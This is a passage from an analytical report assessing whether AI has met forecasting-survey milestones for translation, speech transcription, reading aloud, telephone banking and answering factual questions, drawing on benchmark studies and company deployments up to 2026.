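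It is less clear whether AI meets the demanding reading, which requires it to translate hard material routinely in nearly all popular languages. Earlier graders disagreed about this milestone. The 2025 WMT results come close to testing the demanding reading. In the language pairs where the professional translation did better, the best system was 1.5 points behind for Egyptian Arabic, 3.4 for Japanese and 4.3 for Estonian. For Japanese to Chinese, which WMT scored by error penalties, the difference was less than one minor error per passage. Only Icelandic, which has a few hundred thousand speakers, had a large gap.

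An untrained bilingual would have to be almost as good as a professional to beat these systems, which seems unlikely on deliberately difficult texts. The forecast therefore also counts as met under the demanding reading, in November 2025. This verdict's main weaknesses are that WMT did not test untrained bilinguals and that its texts included no contracts, medical records or poetry.

### Rosetta: an unknown language from one document

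The Rosetta milestone is much harder. A system has to translate an unknown language as well as a team of experts, using only one bilingual document.

The best-known similar test uses Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesian New Guinea and almost no presence online. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues introduced the test in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023). They gave language models material from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences. A person who did not already know Kalamang studied the same material and took the same test.

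The translations were scored with chrF, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters it shares with a reference version. The best models scored 44.7 from Kalamang to English and 45.8 from English to Kalamang. The human learner scored 51.6 and 57.0, respectively.

The models of 2023 could read only part of the grammar book at once. In early 2024, Google put the whole book in Gemini 1.5's prompt and reported that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. This was a large advance, but Rosetta requires translation into English.

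In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the book's explanations of grammar from its example sentences, which come with English translations. Almost all of the benefit to the model came from the examples, rather than from the explanations a student would apply. They also trained a small, conventional translation model on the examples, and it did about as well as a language model that had the whole book.

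This finding is mildly encouraging for Rosetta, where the system gets translated text and no grammar. If models learn mainly from examples, they lose little without the explanations. But a linguist chooses the examples in a grammar to illustrate one construction after another, while an ordinary document may contain some constructions only once or not at all. The Kalamang material also included a list of words with their meanings, which the system in Rosetta must work out for itself.

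The human standard differs as well. The Kalamang learner was one person working from a book, while Rosetta requires the system to match a team of experts, who would presumably include linguists used to analysing unfamiliar languages. Puzzles from linguistics competitions for school students give some idea of that skill. Many consist of a few sentences in an obscure language with their translations, and contestants must infer the rules. In *LingOly* (2024), Bean, Hellsten and colleagues gave language models over a thousand such questions. The best model got 38.7% of the harder ones right. Models have improved greatly since then, so this score is a poor guide to what they can do in late 2026.

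Breaking a cipher is a different task from the Rosetta milestone, though both involve unreadable text. A cipher usually hides a language that the codebreaker already knows. The letters and words keep many of their usual patterns, and a correct solution is easy to recognise because it produces sensible French or Latin. In Rosetta, the script may be legible, but nobody knows how the language works. Success with old coded letters would therefore not show that AI had met the milestone.

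None of these tests shows a system matching a team of experts, so Rosetta counts as unmet on both readings. The verdict on the generous reading is uncertain, because the models tested date from 2023 and 2024 and a leading lab could probably do much better today. Respondents put the chance of success within ten years at only 20%, and the aggregate forecast was 2033.

### Subtitles: a language learned from films

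To meet the Subtitles milestone, a system has to learn to translate a spoken language using what AI Impacts called "unlimited films with subtitles in the new language".

The phrase has two possible meanings, and the first makes the task much easier. It could mean films in the new language with subtitles, presumably in English, so that each line of dialogue comes with a rough translation. Or it could mean that the subtitles are in the new language. If the actors speak it too, the system gets a vast supply of speech with matching transcripts, which is excellent for learning to transcribe the language but gives no direct clue to what any line means.

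No well-known benchmark tests either version with films alone, but researchers have trained systems on similar data. In March 2017, less than a year after the survey, Weiss and colleagues at Google published *Sequence-to-Sequence Models Can Directly Translate Foreign Speech*. They trained a neural network on recordings of Spanish telephone conversations paired with English translations, and it learned to turn Spanish speech directly into English text without needing Spanish transcripts. Films with English subtitles would provide the same kind of training data, but with looser translations and more background noise.

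The nearest equivalent to the harder version is unsupervised speech translation, in which a system learns without any translated examples. This is possible because languages resemble each other in how they use words. The word for "doctor" tends to appear near the words for "hospital" and "patient" in any language. A program can represent the words of each language as points in space, with words that occur in similar contexts close together, and then look for the rotation that best lines up the two sets of points. This produces a crude dictionary, which the program can use to make crude translations. It can then translate English sentences into the other language and train itself to recover the originals from those translations. As the program improves, it produces better translations to practice on.

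Wang, Inaguma and colleagues at Meta used methods of this kind in *Simple and Effective Unsupervised Speech Translation* (2022). Their system learned to transcribe speech without matching transcripts and to translate text without matching translations, and then combined the two. On five languages translated into English, it beat the best conventional systems of two years earlier, apart from those with extra pre-training, by an average of 5 points on BLEU. BLEU is a 100-point scale that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

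This was harder than Subtitles in one respect, because the system had no matching transcripts, which subtitles would supply. But the languages were not new, and they had plenty of recordings and many kinds of written text. The survey's system would have only what people say in films.

On the generous reading, AI met the Subtitles milestone in March 2017, because the question sets no standard of quality and the Spanish experiment is close enough to learning from films with English subtitles. The 2022 results suggest that the harder version was also feasible well before the aggregate forecast of 2026. On the demanding reading, the milestone remains unmet. No lab has taken a language its system had never encountered, trained the system on nothing in that language except films with subtitles in it, and shown that the system can translate what people say.

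## Can AI transcribe speech, read aloud and handle bank calls as well as people?

Transcription is easier to score than translation because a transcript has a right answer and anyone can count the mistakes. The milestone for reading aloud instead depends on how the speech sounds to listeners, and the one for telephone banking depends on whether customers get help without becoming irritated.

### How to count mistakes in a transcript

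The usual measure is word error rate. A scoring program lines up the machine's transcript with a correct one and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. The changes can be substitutions (S), where the machine wrote the wrong word, deletions (D), where it missed a word, or insertions (I), where it added one. With N words in the correct transcript:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

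Suppose a caller says "please send the new card to my office" and the machine writes "please do send the new car to office". The machine inserted "do", substituted "car" for "card" and deleted "my". Three errors in eight spoken words give an error rate of 37.5%. The measure counts all three errors equally, although only "car" would confuse a bank.

The word error rate can exceed 100% because it counts words the system adds. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) found in *Too Good to Be True* that OpenAI's Whisper speech recognition model sometimes got stuck repeating itself. In the worst case, it made more than 20 errors for every word spoken.

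Small differences in the rate mean little because scores depend on conventions, such as whether "gonna" matches "going to". OpenAI found that standardizing such details before scoring could halve the measured rate on some sets of recordings. The transcript used for scoring may also be wrong. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), conversational speech has no objective standard apart from what human transcribers hear.

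### Microsoft's claim of parity in 2016

In October 2016, less than four months after the survey closed, Microsoft announced in *Historic achievement* that its system recognised words in conversation as well as people do. The system got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard, a set of telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic.

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) measured the human error rate by slipping the test recordings into a weekly batch of work for a commercial transcription firm. One professional typed each transcript and another corrected it. They got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of more casual calls between friends and relatives. A revised version of the paper gave the system's error rates as 5.8% and 11.0%.

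IBM repeated the human test more carefully in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Three transcribers listened to the calls several times, and a fourth checked their work. The best of the three got 5.1% of words wrong on Switchboard and only 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system got 5.5% and 10.3% wrong, so it was close to the best transcriber on Switchboard's calls between strangers but far behind on CallHome's calls between friends. Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training recordings, which gave machines a chance to learn those voices.

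Microsoft matched the 5.1% error rate in August 2017. The dispute over which professionals to measure hardly matters, because the survey's standard is a typical person, and most people would do worse than either group. The bigger problem is that the recordings were clear telephone calls, while the milestone requires a variety of accents in a noisy place. In its 2017 announcement, Microsoft still listed accented speech and noisy rooms with distant microphones among the unsolved problems.

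### Whisper against professional transcribers

OpenAI released Whisper in 2022, after training it on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which described the model, offered an explanation for why systems with superhuman test scores did so badly on other recordings. People taking a transcription test have usually not practised on that kind of recording, while developers had usually trained the machine on many hours of it. Systems trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, could match or beat a person on other recordings from that collection, but they made roughly twice as many errors as the same person on different kinds of speech.

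OpenAI tested Whisper without training it on the test collections. Whisper and an older system, wav2vec 2.0, both got 2.7% of words wrong on clear LibriSpeech recordings, but Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average across the other collections. Overall, Whisper was about as accurate on unfamiliar speech as the one person in the comparison.

OpenAI also had five professional services transcribe 25 recordings, including broadcasts, meetings, and telephone and internet calls. The four services that relied entirely on people beat Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point, and the fifth, whose transcribers had help from a computer, beat it by 1.15 points. Three months later Speechmatics (2023), a company that sells speech recognition, announced that its system had overtaken human transcribers on the collection that OpenAI's 25 recordings came from.

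Whisper made many more errors on some other recordings. It got 16.2% of words wrong in interviews with African American speakers, 25.5% at dinner parties, and 36.4% in meetings recorded by a single distant microphone. Many people would struggle with these recordings too, so the figures alone do not show whether Whisper was worse than a typical person.

### People and machines in the same noise

Several researchers have since tested people and machines on the same noisy recordings. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native British English listeners with Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The speakers sometimes wore a cotton face mask, and the background noise was either a static-like hiss or the sound of a pub. The sentences had no context and were hard to guess from their opening words. According to UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition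 on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Whisper's largest version, large-v3, beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. The listeners did better than wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper's default version.

Pub noise is the condition most like the milestone's "noisy environment", and the milestone requires only a draw. But when the listeners missed something, they tended to write a fragment of the sentence, while Whisper was more likely to produce a complete, grammatical sentence with the wrong content. Whisper's kind of error is harder for a reader to notice.

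*Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* (2024) addressed the milestone's other condition, a variety of accents. It played four speech recognition systems noisy recordings of people speaking a second language, and one of them, Whisper, was at least as accurate as human listeners. As in the British experiment, Whisper's mistakes differed from the listeners', especially when the noise was loud.

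Machines most clearly outperformed people in a May 2026 study by De Oliveira and colleagues. Twenty people transcribed English recordings that averaged 11 seconds, and could pause and replay them freely. In the noisy recordings, the noise ranged from slightly louder than the speech to much quieter. The table shows the percentage of words that people and three of the systems got right.

| | Clean recordings | Noisy recordings |
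|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| Parakeet (Nvidia) | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% |

The people made nearly three times as many errors as Parakeet on the noisy recordings. The experiment was small, with only three noisy recordings per person, but a gap of nine points is large. De Oliveira and colleagues also tested only fairly small models that run quickly, so a leading lab could probably have built better ones.

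Other comparisons favoured people. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* tested Arabic speech at four levels of noise. With the three kinds of error added together, sighted listeners made about 37 errors per 100 words, a program called TurboScribe made 41 and Whisper made 44. Blind listeners made only 21. Both programs missed fewer words than the sighted listeners but inserted about three times as many extra words.

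People also did best overall in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), which used speech damaged by errors in digital radio transmission. A program based on Whisper beat them under one radio standard when bursts of errors were short, but fell behind as the bursts grew longer.

*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reported the biggest human advantage. With noise as loud as the speech, people recognized 80% of the key words, while a large speech recognition model had error rates above 80% in heavy noise. This gap is hard to reconcile with the May 2026 results, which included some noise at about the same level. The human figures came from nine volunteers and earlier studies, so the comparison was looser.

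The same study's result for overlapping voices is more convincing. When two people spoke at once, the machine often mixed pieces of both sentences. Its accuracy improved significantly when another program separated the voices first. People separate voices without thinking about it, and noisy places often have other people talking.

### Dinner parties and meetings

The CHiME challenges, a series of contests for speech recognition systems, focus on such places. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed two recent rounds, to which nine teams submitted 32 systems. The recordings came from dinner parties, interviews and office meetings, with microphones placed around the room. The systems had to work out how many people were present, who was speaking and what they said.

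The best systems had an error rate of about 11% on short office meetings with four to eight people. Cornell and colleagues concluded that spontaneous speech in difficult surroundings was still hard to transcribe accurately, even for several large systems working together. Their measure also counts correct words attributed to the wrong speaker as errors, although the Transcribe milestone does not mention identifying speakers. Without a human score on the same recordings, nobody can tell whether 11% is better or worse than a typical person would manage.

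They also found that the error rate can matter little in practice. Language models summarised the meetings about as well from transcripts with error rates above 50% as from the best transcripts, apparently because the models could reconstruct most of the important content.

The main public rankings do not settle the question either, because they compare machines with each other. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranks 86 systems on 12 collections of speech. General-purpose models now transcribe speech too. Brown University's *Comparing Speech-to-text Models*, a guide for users of its transcription service, covers Google's Gemini alongside the specialised Whisper and Qwen3-ASR.

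### Has AI met the Transcribe milestone?

On the generous reading, AI met the milestone in December 2022, when OpenAI published its comparison of Whisper with professional transcribers. Whisper nearly matched them on varied recordings, and a typical person would have made more mistakes than the professionals did. The 2024 studies confirmed the result for noisy speech and foreign accents. The aggregate forecast was 2024, so progress was slightly faster than respondents expected.

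The milestone counts as unmet on the demanding reading, which includes hard cases such as transcribing speakers with many different accents in a crowded room where other people are talking. A typical person copes with this fairly well, but Whisper only matched British listeners in pub noise, did worse than sighted listeners in Arabic, and had no good way to separate two voices. It is a close call, and earlier graders also disagreed about Transcribe. The studies that favour people mostly tested systems that were no longer the best by mid-2026, and a test of a leading lab's newest model at a real party might well change the result.

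### Read aloud: can listeners tell?

Computer voices were still recognisably artificial in 2016, but by 2025 they were hard to tell from human ones. A team including Nadine Lavan of Queen Mary University of London used ElevenLabs software to make 40 clones of real people's voices and 40 other synthetic voices. Listeners then judged whether each voice was human or artificial.

Speech Technology's *AI Voices Indistinguishable from Human Ones, Study Finds* reported that listeners took cloned voices for human 58% of the time and real voices for human 62% of the time. At those rates, a listener judging an equal mix would be right about 62% of the real voices and 42% of the clones, or 52% overall, which is barely better than chance. The listeners called real voices artificial more than a third of the time.

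The team needed only a few minutes of recorded speech, little expertise and "almost no money" to make the clones, Lavan said in Queen Mary University of London's *AI-generated voices now indistinguishable from real human voices*. A leading lab with a year to work on the problem could presumably do better.

But the milestone also requires an expert listener and a comparison with a voice actor, who is paid to sound expressive. An audio engineer or a casting director might notice an odd breath or a stress on the wrong word that most people miss. Voice actors also vary their pace and tone over a whole passage, so a clone that sounds right for one sentence may become monotonous after a page.

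Other studies suggest what an expert could listen for. Voice clones often fail to reproduce how a speaker's pitch moves, according to *Finding the Human Voice in AI* (Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues, 2025). Clones can also be easier to understand than the original speakers. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments*, listeners hearing speech in noise understood 54.1% of what real speakers said and 67.5% of what their clones said. Any consistent difference could help an expert identify a clone, even one that makes the speech clearer.

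A convincing test with experts would need many recordings, because a short one can easily miss a real difference. If an expert could pick the synthetic recording out of a pair 60% of the time, the organisers would need roughly 150 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance threshold.

On the generous reading, which lets a person choose the best of several recordings, AI met the Read aloud milestone in 2025, the year the aggregate forecast predicted. If the average clone nearly passes with ordinary listeners, the best recording of a short passage would probably fool many experts. On the demanding reading, the milestone counts as unmet, because Lavan's results do not show that an expert would routinely fail to tell a machine from a voice actor over a long passage. A well-run test with professionals could show this.

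### Phone bank: why a call is harder than its parts

A telephone banking system needs both of the skills above, and it also has to understand what the caller wants, check the caller's identity, follow the bank's rules and carry out actions in the bank's computers, such as cancelling a card. AI Impacts's examples of the one-off tasks included in the milestone are helping to order a replacement card and explaining how to use part of the bank's website. The system must do all this without annoying customers more than a human operator would.

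Small error rates add up over a call. Suppose errors are independent. A program that recognizes each digit correctly 99% of the time will get a 16-digit card number entirely right only 85% of the time. If a request takes five steps and the program completes each one 95% of the time, it will finish 77% of requests. A good operator, human or machine, catches many such errors by reading details back to the caller, but each extra check lengthens the call and can annoy the caller.

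Researchers use simulated customers to test the part of this work that involves following rules and taking action. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues had one language model play a customer of an online shop or an airline and another play the service agent. The agent received a policy document and access to a database, and it succeeded if the database ended in the right state. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. It was also inconsistent, with a less than 25% chance of completing the same shop task eight times in a row.

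Progress since then has been fast. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had completed 96.7% of the telephone company tasks in a successor to the test. In these tasks the agent also has to guide customers through steps on their own phones, which is similar to explaining a bank's website. But the conversations took place in text, and tests with simulated customers are weak evidence of how irritating real ones would find the service.

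### What happened when companies tried it

Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, reported one of the largest early successes. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer chats in a month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%. In May 2025, however, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company's emphasis on cost had lowered quality and that it was hiring people for customer service again. The assistant worked by text, so it avoided the difficulties of speech.

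After trying a voice bot on its telephone lines, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in late July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reported that the Finance Sector Union disputed this, using information from its members, and complained to Australia's workplace tribunal. According to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025), calls had risen, and managers had to arrange overtime.

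In August the bank reversed the decision and admitted it had been wrong to declare the jobs redundant, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. It let the affected staff stay, move to other work or leave voluntarily.

The bank's figures were puzzling even before the reversal. Spread over 45 jobs, 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls per person per working day, well short of a full workload unless the calls were very long or the staff worked few hours. The bank's planning may therefore have contributed as much to the mistake as the bot did.

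The episode is also weaker evidence about the milestone than it appears. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* reports that the bot's job was to triage incoming calls, which means finding out what callers wanted and directing them to the right place. It was not a full replacement for an operator, and it was probably not the best bot a leading lab could have built.

### Has AI met the Phone bank milestone?

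On the generous reading, the milestone was met in August 2025. By then a language model could complete nearly all of a demanding set of customer service tasks, other programs could handle the listening and speaking, and Klarna had reported that its customers were as happy with a machine as with a person. This conclusion is less certain than the one for Transcribe, because it combines evidence about separate parts of the job and Klarna later had doubts about quality. The aggregate forecast, 2024, was slightly early.

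On the demanding reading, the milestone has not been met. A bank's AI system would have to routinely handle calls from frightened fraud victims, bereaved relatives and people who do not know what they need, in any common accent and over a bad line, and leave them no more annoyed than a human operator would. Neither Klarna nor Commonwealth Bank achieved that. On this reading, the 90% confidence expressed under the fixed-probabilities framing was misplaced.

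## Can AI answer factual questions better than an expert with internet access?

To meet the Factoid or Open quest milestone, a machine has to give better answers than an expert on the subject who can look things up. Researchers have seldom compared machines with such experts. Most tests check models' answers against an answer key, and when people take the same test, they are usually hired generalists.

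### What the three milestones cover

The short facts in Factoid can be less clear-cut than they look. The survey's examples include the poison in oleander, which is oleandrin, and the number of lizard species in Great Britain, which is harder to settle. Britain has three native species, including the legless slow worm, but the number is higher if it includes the released wall lizards that now breed in southern England.

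"Open quest" covers questions that need an explanation. One example from AI Impacts is why lights dim when a microwave comes on. Slight dimming is usually harmless and happens because the oven draws a lot of current, which lowers the voltage on a circuit it shares with the lights. Strong dimming, or dimming all over the house, can mean a loose connection, which is a fire risk. An electrician would mention both possibilities. Another example is when home insurance covers a new roof, which depends on the policy and on what damaged the old one.

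The survey item on unknown questions covers questions that the evidence does not settle. One example is whether the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, is extinct. The last known one died in a Hobart zoo in 1936, but people still report sightings. A good answer would explain this and say that the species is almost certainly extinct. A harder example is what causes the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones, which scholars have debated for decades.

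Factoid and Open quest both require a model to find its answers on the internet, so a model that answers correctly from memory meets neither.

### From recall to search

A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text, because storing the name of a poison, for example, helps it predict the next word in a sentence about that poison. It stores facts across its internal numbers, strongly if they appear in thousands of documents but perhaps barely at all if they appear only once or twice. The model can still produce a fluent guess about a rare fact, which researchers call a hallucination if it is false. In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a collection written by quiz enthusiasts, without looking anything up.

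In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model read a question and wrote a search query for Bing. It then issued one command at a time to open a link, scroll, find a phrase or quote a passage. The browser saved each quotation with the title of its page. When the model had enough material, it wrote an answer from the quotations and cited them.

The team first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. People also compared pairs of answers, and the team trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the second model rated highest.

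Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They were therefore much like those in Open quest, and some, such as why society treats certain words as bad, had no definite answer. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with ties counted as half. The demonstrators had the same access to the web as the model, but they were not experts on each topic. WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, which was below human performance.

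### Short facts

The best-known test of short facts is SimpleQA. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) designed it to be hard for models to answer from memory, as they describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One of its 4,326 questions is which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. The people who wrote the questions kept one only if OpenAI's models had failed in at least one of four attempts and a second person had independently found the same answer. GPT-4o got 38.2% right without searching, and o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, got 42.7%.

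Wei and colleagues also had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 94.4% of the answers correct. They then examined the other 56. The grader had made a mistake in 15 cases, and the question was ambiguous or otherwise faulty in 28. Only 13 were the person's own errors, such as misreading a source, so the person was wrong on about 1.3% of sound questions. This figure understates how often people make mistakes, because two people had already agreed on every answer, which removed many questions that people find difficult.

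Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later removed faulty and repetitive questions from the test (the original had 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded) and kept 1,000 difficult ones for *SimpleQA Verified*. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best from memory, answering 55.3% correctly. When the researchers let models use tools such as search, performance was "near perfect". They gave no exact figure, and because SimpleQA's answers are online, a model could in principle find the answer key. Still, the improvement is so large that search clearly corrects most of the models' errors.

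On short factual questions, an AI and a careful person who can both search are therefore about equally accurate, and it would be hard to prove that either is better. If the AI made half as many mistakes as the person, 0.65% against 1.3%, each would have to answer roughly 3,600 questions for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Wei and colleagues estimate that 3% of the entries in SimpleQA's answer key are faulty, which could easily obscure such a small gap.

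### Facts that are hard to find

Harder questions separate people from machines more clearly. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores on it rose from 30% to over 90% in barely ten months. By September 2026, *AREX-2* (2026) reported 84.0% for an agent whose developers had added no new search tasks to its training. The milestones do not require a machine to answer these questions, which are the opposite of "easily googleable", but a machine that can find very obscure facts should have little trouble with the oleander question.

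*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave BrowseComp questions to professional annotators, who could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the questions they tried. The 11 models in the same study scored between 51% and 77%.

Part of the models' advantage was memory. One model, MiniMax M2.5, got 44.5% of BrowseComp questions right in at least one of four attempts with no search at all. When the researchers let six models search a collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the right answers, the models' average score fell from 26.1% with no search to 6.2%. More than half of their search queries came from their own guesses rather than from anything they had read. The models were often guessing an answer and then looking for confirmation, so it is doubtful whether they found those answers on the internet.

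To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure events from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, they scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 31% for people, and eight of the 11 models beat the human score. Their lead was much smaller than on BrowseComp. The comparison was somewhat unfair to people, because the researchers had discarded any question that one of three annotators solved within 30 minutes.

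*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a Korean test, shows how AI errors differ from human ones. It gave 60 questions to four native Korean speakers, who had 30 minutes per question and could use search engines but not chatbots. GPT-5.5 answered the same questions with a limit of ten searches per question.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 7 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26 | 24 | 10 |

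GPT-5.5 found almost three times as many answers, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong ones. When people did answer, they were right 56% of the time, against 52% for the model. Wei and colleagues suggest a way to take this into account, which is to subtract a penalty, p, for each wrong answer:

score = right answers − p × wrong answers

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains (p = 1), the people and GPT-5.5 tie at 2 points each. With any larger penalty, the people win. Someone might prefer the model for settling a bet, but a person who admits to not knowing for checking the dose of a medicine. However, half of the 60 questions came from a set that Lee and colleagues had built to defeat AI models. On the other half, GPT-5.5 got 15 right and the people got one.

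Zhao and colleagues built an even harder test, using a program to generate questions from the links between millions of Wikipedia articles. GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, answered only 34.74% correctly. This result is only weak evidence about the milestones, because an expert with a search engine might do far worse and the questions are not easy to google.

### Doctors in their own specialties

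The people in those comparisons could search, but they were not experts on the subject. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, comes much closer to the survey's standard. Doctors wrote its marking criteria and its conversations, which cover consultations, medical research and clinical documents. TechTarget reported that OpenAI also had doctors write responses to tasks in their specialty, with web access and no time limit.

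The doctors scored 43.7, and GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The test was designed to be difficult for the models. About a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI had increased the share of the hardest conversations 3.5-fold.

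The result has weaknesses as evidence for Open quest. OpenAI made both the test and the winning product, so its idea of a good response may have shaped both. Marking against a list of criteria also tends to reward thoroughness, which can help a model that covers every point in seconds over a specialist who may leave out what seems obvious. Some of the tasks also involve drafting documents rather than answering questions.

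But a lead of 15 points over specialists is large, and the questions were much harder than the one about the microwave. Cheaper systems also gained this ability quickly. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, released to free users in May 2026, performed about as well as the company's latest frontier models across a range of health tests.

### Errors in the products people use

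Studies of products on the market have found weaker results. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the largest in October 2025. According to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

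The 45% includes answers that the journalists marked down for poor sourcing, missing context or confusing opinion with fact, as well as those with false statements. Sourcing was the most common problem. About a fifth of the answers had major problems with accuracy, which is a high rate for products that people use to follow the news. News is difficult for a language model because the facts may have changed since its training, so the model has to find the latest article and read it correctly.

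Sourcing was also the weakness in an earlier test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Fortune (2025) reported that eight AI search tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time when researchers asked them to identify and cite news articles, and that their answers rarely expressed uncertainty.

In a more recent audit for the *New York Times*, the start-up Oumi used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to test AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the summaries were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. But the linked pages failed to support 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3.

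According to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Google objected that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another, and that the test was old, full of errors and unlike real searches. The complaint about errors is partly right, but Wei and colleagues estimate that errors affect only about 3% of the questions, so they probably account for about a third of the summaries' apparent mistakes. A bigger gap in the audit is that Oumi did not check whether people would have done better with ordinary search results, as The Decoder pointed out.

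The American radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested both chatbots and ordinary search engines with queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

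These studies tested products that companies chose to offer, often for free and to huge numbers of people. Google has to produce its summaries almost instantly and cheaply, while the survey's question is about the best system a leading lab could build. A lab could let a model search for several minutes, check each claim against its source and decline to answer if the evidence was weak.

### How many mistakes does "any question" allow?

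No machine or expert could answer every question correctly, so the fair test is whether the machine makes fewer mistakes than the expert, which is a demanding standard for short facts. Wei and colleagues' human answerer scored 94.4% on a sample of SimpleQA, and Google's AI Overviews scored 91% on the whole set. The comparison is rough because the graders differed, but the summaries probably did worse than an ordinary person who took the time to look things up. After allowing for faulty questions, they were wrong perhaps 6% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the person. The "near perfect" models that Haas and colleagues described may have matched the person, but nobody can say whether they did better without an exact figure.

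An expert might do better still. A reptile specialist, for example, would know at once that the number of British lizard species depends on whether introduced species count. But expertise probably helps little with facts that anyone can find in one search. It matters more for open-ended questions, although experts' answers to those also vary more. The specialists in OpenAI's test scored only 43.7 out of 100 with unlimited time, so a machine can make many mistakes on such questions and still beat them.

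### Has AI met the three milestones?

Earlier graders ruled that ChatGPT had met the Factoid and Open quest milestones, but the direct evidence came later. On the generous reading, AI met Factoid in September 2025, when Haas and colleagues reported near-perfect scores with search. Their models were roughly as accurate as a careful person and much faster, which is enough on the easiest interpretation of "better". The BrowseComp comparison of May 2026, in which models found obscure facts far more often than people did, supports this verdict. The aggregate forecast was 2023, so respondents may have been slightly too optimistic, though a lab could probably have built such a system well before anyone published the results.

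AI met the generous reading of Open quest in April 2026, when OpenAI published its comparison with specialists. It covers only medicine, but medical experts train for a long time and the questions were deliberately difficult. WebGPT had already matched non-experts across a wide range of topics. Together, the two results are enough to meet the generous reading for ordinary questions about wiring or insurance, and the date matches the aggregate forecast of 2026.

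The earliest date is December 2021, when WebGPT's answers to open-ended questions were as good as those of people who had researched the same questions. The milestone requires only "good" answers. However, WebGPT could skip a question by labelling it controversial, which might have excluded the question about chiropractors. The aggregate forecast of 2026 was about five years too late.

On the demanding reading, both Factoid and Open quest remain unmet. Because the expert can now use chatbots, a machine would have to beat someone who can consult the same machine and correct its mistakes. It could still do so, because experts sometimes reject a machine's correct answers, but someone would have to show that it does so across many subjects. The machine would also have to find its answers by searching, but the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments suggest that models often start from a guess.

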